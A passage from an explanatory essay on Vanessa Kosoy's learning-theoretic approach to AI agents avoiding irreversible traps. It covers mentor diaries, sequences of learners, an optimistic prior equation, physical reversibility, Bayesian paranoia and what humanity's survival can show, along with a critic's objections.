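She answered that the mentor should keep a diary of its reasoning. The diary is part of the environment, and the agent assumes that writing in it has no side effects. The agent takes only actions that the mentor might take, so it has to keep the diary too. The mentor can then read the diary and carry on with the plan.

The critic replied that this solved only part of the problem. Suppose the agent is carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor, and the mentor doesn't understand reactors. The agent could explain the plan in the diary first, but that would amount to requiring the agent to be transparent. Kosoy accepted the comparison and said the interesting point was that nobody would have to build in the transparency separately, because the mentor wouldn't build a reactor without having seen an explanation of reactors, so the agent wouldn't either.

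Kosoy's reply explains why the agent would hold back from a plan that the mentor doesn't understand. It doesn't show that the mentor can tell a correct explanation from a merely convincing one, and a mentor who approves a bad plan because its explanation is convincing is no longer sane. If no explanation could make the mentor carry out the best plan, the second condition fails instead, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent finds the best policy. Kosoy said she would like to see a formal analysis of the diary but didn't give one.

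## Does the real world belong to a learnable class?

A mentor who knows where the traps are must have learned this somehow. Children learn about many dangers from their parents, who learned about them from earlier generations. In her 2018 research agenda, Kosoy pointed out that this doesn't explain where the knowledge first came from, because humanity as a whole had no mentor. Evolution supplied some knowledge through human genes, but it had no mentor either.

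Her tentative explanation is that humanity lives in a relatively favorable environment and, on some level, knows it. A single person or small group can hardly lead everyone into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely coordinate to try the same unusual thing at once. She therefore compares human history, very roughly, to episodic learning in which each human life is one episode. The critic who raised the objections about the 5 per cent hypothesis and the diary disputed much of this.

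The explanation depends on what tools people have. In the 1980s and 1990s the doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo sought weapons that could kill nearly everyone. It failed, but such weapons are probably easier to develop now. Kosoy remarked that her hypothesis gives little reason for optimism about surviving advanced AI, but later called the remark very speculative.

### A sequence of more powerful learners

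Kosoy asked why, in billions of years, evolution never produced a gene sequence that destroyed all life. She found it hard to think of any answer except that causing so much destruction is difficult. She also suggested that evolution, humanity, and individuals or small groups form a sequence of learners, and that artificial general intelligence may be next. Each learner inherits the knowledge of the one before and pursues its goals with more power.

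Her condition is that there is a sequence of learning algorithms A₀, A₁, A₂, …, possibly infinite and each more powerful than the last, such that in our environment:

1. A₀ falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₀, which is small.
2. If A₀ runs for T₀ steps, with ε₀T₀ much smaller than 1, and A₁ then takes over after updating on what A₀ observed, A₁ falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₁, also small.
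3. The same holds when A₂ takes over from A₁, and so on.

The learners can be separate agents or stages of exploration by a single agent. In the earlier example with three patches of ground and a pit, A₀ could wait on patch 1 and count tremors, and A₁ could step forward if the count showed it was safe.

The condition leaves open how the risks add up. The total chance of ruin is at most ε₀T₀ + ε₁T₁ + ε₂T₂ + …. With an independent risk of 1 per cent at every stage, the chance of getting through 100 stages would be only 37 per cent. If the risk instead started at 1 per cent and halved at each stage, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. For a class to be learnable, the total must also tend to zero as the horizon grows, and the learners must find out enough to act well.

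The two buttons show a more basic difficulty. If A₁ presses A, the condition holds in X and fails in Y, and if A₁ presses B, the reverse is true. The condition therefore excludes one of the two environments, but which one depends on our choice of learner. Unless we restrict the learners independently, the condition is nearly empty, like the assumption that some base policy avoids traps. To that extent, Kosoy seems right to concede that assumptions of this kind may amount to no more than assuming that the prior is learnable.

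Kosoy suggests that the hypotheses might form a hierarchy, so that the agent first learns which broad class its environment belongs to, then which narrower class, and so on. The environment would be favorable if the agent could learn the early levels safely and if those levels predicted every trap in the later ones. This would restrict what the world can be like only if someone specified the levels in advance, which Kosoy hasn't done.

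### Reasoning or trial and error

The critic's main objection was that people avoid traps by thinking. The critic cited the response to CFCs, which deplete the ozone layer, and mutually assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that deters nuclear war. Dealing with CFCs took scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime.

Kosoy replied that by "learning" she means only that the true environment is initially unknown, whatever goes on inside the agent. Each generation can start from what earlier ones found out. The critic answered that if lives were episodes, people would be born with that knowledge, and that history consists of summarizing data, building models and communicating. Kosoy thought this took her comparison too literally.

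This part of the dispute is largely about words. Regret depends on what an agent does, so an agent can have low or high regret whether it reasons or experiments. But the critic has a point about the existing theorems, and Kosoy agrees that most known regret bounds have a trial-and-error form, since they require many times as many steps as the environment takes to reset or settle down. She hopes to get better bounds by separating fast processes from slow ones and small-scale from large-scale ones, so that an agent could extrapolate without waiting for a full cycle.

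The two examples also differ. As far as Kosoy knows, people acted on CFCs only after some damage was apparent, and no small group could have used CFCs to destroy humanity. People therefore had a warning and time to respond, unlike with a danger they must handle correctly at the first attempt. Nuclear war is closer to that kind of danger. The critic argued that fully exploring our present situation would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence and nuclear winter. Kosoy answered that we already know enough from earlier stages to see that nuclear war is a bad idea, and that she wants to describe the environments in which such knowledge always comes in time.

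The critic also pointed out that most species have gone extinct, and that a disaster killing 99 per cent of people would be unacceptable even if the survivors could rebuild. A proof that our world has no traps in the limiting sense wouldn't answer the second point, because causing such a disaster isn't a trap in that sense if people eventually recover completely, even after 10,000 years.

### A prior that favors learnable environments

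Kosoy also tried to build optimism into the prior. Let ξ₀ be the prior the agent would otherwise have, and let Reg(π, μ) be the regret of policy π in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The optimistic prior ξ is a solution of

ξ(μ) = ξ₀(μ) · exp(−β · Reg(π_ξ, μ)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and π_ξ is the Bayes-optimal policy for ξ with some random errors added. This is a fixed-point equation because the prior determines the policy, and the policy's regret determines the prior. An environment loses probability if the agent would do badly in it.

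Kosoy compares this to a cooperative game in which one player chooses the environment, the other chooses the policy, and both want low regret. The parameter β sets how optimistic the agent is about being able to learn its environment. A second parameter, θ, sets the size of the random errors, and so how much the agent relies on being able to learn despite them. She leaves open how to choose β and θ.

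The two-button problem shows what the equation can do. Let x be the probability of X, and suppose the initial prior gives X and Y equal weight. Suppose also that the agent presses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−κ(2x − 1))), so that a larger κ means fewer errors. The regret is 1 − p in X and p in Y, and the equation becomes

x = 1/(1 + e^(−β(2p − 1))).

One solution is x = p = 1/2, which changes nothing. If βκ is greater than 4, there are two more. With β = κ = 10, x is about 0.99995 in one and 0.00005 in the other. In both, the agent becomes almost certain which button is good without any evidence, and if it is wrong, it almost certainly goes to hell. Kosoy considered allowing only Pareto-efficient solutions, those where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. Here that would discard the sensible solution, x = p = 1/2, and keep the two overconfident ones.

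We can add an environment W in which both buttons lead to heaven, with initial probabilities of 10 per cent for W and 45 per cent each for X and Y. The solution that treats the buttons alike has regret 1/2 in X and Y and 0 in W. With β = 10, the probability of W rises to 94 per cent, and the agent comes to believe that the buttons are harmless only because it would do badly if they weren't.

The critic called the equation a hack and compared it to assuming that things end up lower than expected instead of having a theory of gravity. These examples support the complaint. Kosoy had offered the equation only as a possible starting point and said the random errors in particular needed more thought.

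### Physical reasons why mistakes may stay small

The critic then listed features of our universe that do help agents avoid traps. Physical laws are the same at all places and times, so agents can apply what they learn in one place elsewhere. Effects spread locally, and most eventually dissipate, for example into heat. An earthquake has many immediate effects, but much later, roughly all that matters is how much production and health people lost. The critic counted the butterfly effect as further evidence, since agents can treat unpredictable effects statistically, like heat.

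Small systems also often resemble large ones, as a city resembles a nation, so people can use the small systems as models of the large ones. When many agents try different strategies, the agents that succeed can take over the resources of those that fail.

Together, such features can make even the two-button problem manageable. Suppose 10,000 people each have their own panel, all the panels have the same good button, and the reward at each step is the average over all the people. One person presses A while the others watch. If A is the wrong button, that person gets nothing from then on, but everyone else presses B at the next step. The regret over a million steps is then about 101. It still grows linearly, by one ten-thousandth per step, so it becomes negligible only if the number of panels grows with the horizon. The method works because each press affects only one panel but everyone can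 learn from it. If all 10,000 people shared one panel, the original problem would return.

Kosoy considered the listed principles reasonable. She concluded that locality, dissipation and the presence of many agents are together a special case of the broader assumption that the environment is effectively reversible for humanity as a whole as long as nobody applies too much optimization power. Physics isn't strictly reversible, since disorder tends to increase, but people can replace what they break if they have a lasting source of usable energy such as the sun. She would also allow irreversible changes if they stay local and there is enough space elsewhere.

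She suggests measuring optimization power by how far a policy departs from some baseline, perhaps also accounting for computational complexity. A simple version of this measure bounds the risk of falling into a trap. Suppose the baseline falls into a trap with probability 1 in a million, and the agent makes no course of events more than 1,000 times as likely as the baseline does. The agent then falls into a trap with probability at most 1 in 1,000. If the permitted factor is a million, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. So the assumption gives the least protection against the most powerful learners, the ones the layered condition was meant to cover.

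Computers are an exception to dissipation, because a small change in one can have large and predictable effects. The critic observed that agents often build and maintain such systems deliberately, and that at least some agents can then understand them. Kosoy thought a theory might be able to use this to go beyond reversibility, but she didn't know how to formalize it or whether it was justified.

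### Giving up the guarantee

Kosoy asked the critic which assumption would rule out X or Y in the two-button problem, since no learnable class can contain both. The critic answered that we shouldn't rule out either, and that we should instead give up asymptotic optimality and choose the action with the highest expected utility under a good fixed prior, as AIXI does. The critic thought asymptotic optimality makes sense for bounded problems but not for steering a civilization. The critic also doubted that our world is favorable in Kosoy's sense, and so objected to treating an algorithm as safe in our world just because it is safe in favorable environments.

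Kosoy can answer part of this. Her standard lets the discount factor approach 1 and counts losses from the first step. It doesn't require an agent to try everything, unlike the standard in Cohen and colleagues' later theorem about agents that eventually destroy or incapacitate themselves. But the safety objection still holds, because a theorem about a class doesn't apply to an environment outside it.

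A fixed prior has its own weakness, which Kosoy calls "Bayesian paranoia". Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step while it keeps its left arm down, and believes that raising the arm would lead to 0.6 per step forever with probability 80 per cent and to hell with probability 20 per cent. Raising the arm is worth 0.48 per step on average, so the agent never raises it, however long its horizon, and never finds out whether the danger was real. This caution may be paranoid or prudent, depending on where the 20 per cent came from.

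The critic suggested that evolution selects among many simple priors, because animals whose priors suit our world survive. Kosoy's intuition was that intelligent agents can't work well in our world just by coincidence, and that a theory which treats their success as a coincidence misses part of what intelligence is. For example, people worry that a hostile AI would very probably kill them in this universe, not only in imagined ones. The critic eventually agreed that a theory should explain why there is a simple prior that works well in our universe, and that Bayesian theory doesn't explain this for agents with limited computing power. Kosoy expects such a prior to be simple, to give the true environment a high probability, and to be approximately learnable. The first two properties aren't enough, since an agent that gives X and Y a probability of 1/2 each has a simple prior but still can't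 learn which button is good.

The two proposals lead to the same policy when the class is countable and learnable, because the Bayes-optimal policy then learns the class. When the prior is unlearnable, the critic would accept the bet implied by the prior, while Kosoy would look for a reason to change the prior. The critic agreed that specifying the right prior is hard and that learning theory might help, but didn't expect the theory to produce an algorithm that people would trust with big decisions.

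### What survival can show

Suppose humanity's chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 per century in a favorable world and 1 in 100 in a dangerous one. The chance of surviving 2,000 centuries is then 82 per cent in the favorable world and about 1 in 500 million in the dangerous one. An outside observer who had picked out humanity in advance and then saw it survive that long would therefore have very strong evidence that our world is favorable.

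People are not in that position, because they can only observe that humanity has survived. In both worlds, everyone who looks back over 2,000 centuries of human history sees no extinction, so on this reasoning survival is not evidence for either world. Others argue that a person is more likely to be alive in a world where more people live, so being alive is evidence for the safer world. The disagreement is unresolved, and a safety argument shouldn't depend on the second view.

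This problem applies directly to Kosoy's question about why evolution never produced a gene sequence that destroyed all life, since nobody would be here to ask if it had. It also applies to part of her case for optimism, that early experimenters with electricity, magnetism and chemicals didn't destroy the world, even though they didn't know enough to be sure they wouldn't.

Disasters that leave witnesses are better evidence. If experiments that could destroy the world usually came with many more that could destroy only a city, people could learn from how often cities were destroyed. If five such disasters were expected, the chance of seeing none would be below 1 per cent. But this works only if small disasters accompany large ones, and a danger that begins abruptly would produce no small disasters to learn from. We can also observe the extinction of other species, as the critic's remark illustrates,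 but this shows only that ruin is possible, not how often exploration causes it.

Kosoy also observed that when physicists did worry about destroying the world, they already knew enough to name a specific danger. Her examples are Edward Teller's suggestion during the Manhattan Project that an atomic bomb might set off a fusion reaction throughout the atmosphere, and later concerns about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. These cases show that physicists can identify a possible danger before an experiment. But neither danger was real, so the cases don't show that physicists would foresee a real one.

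Even a record free of selection effects would mostly be about earlier learners. After 3,000 independent trials of one policy without ruin, we could reject a risk above 1 in 1,000 per trial with 95 per cent confidence, but a new and more powerful learner has no such record. Kosoy's sequence has had only two transitions, from evolution to humanity and from humanity to individuals and small groups. If each had carried a 50 per cent chance of ruin, there would still have been a 25 per cent chance that both went well.
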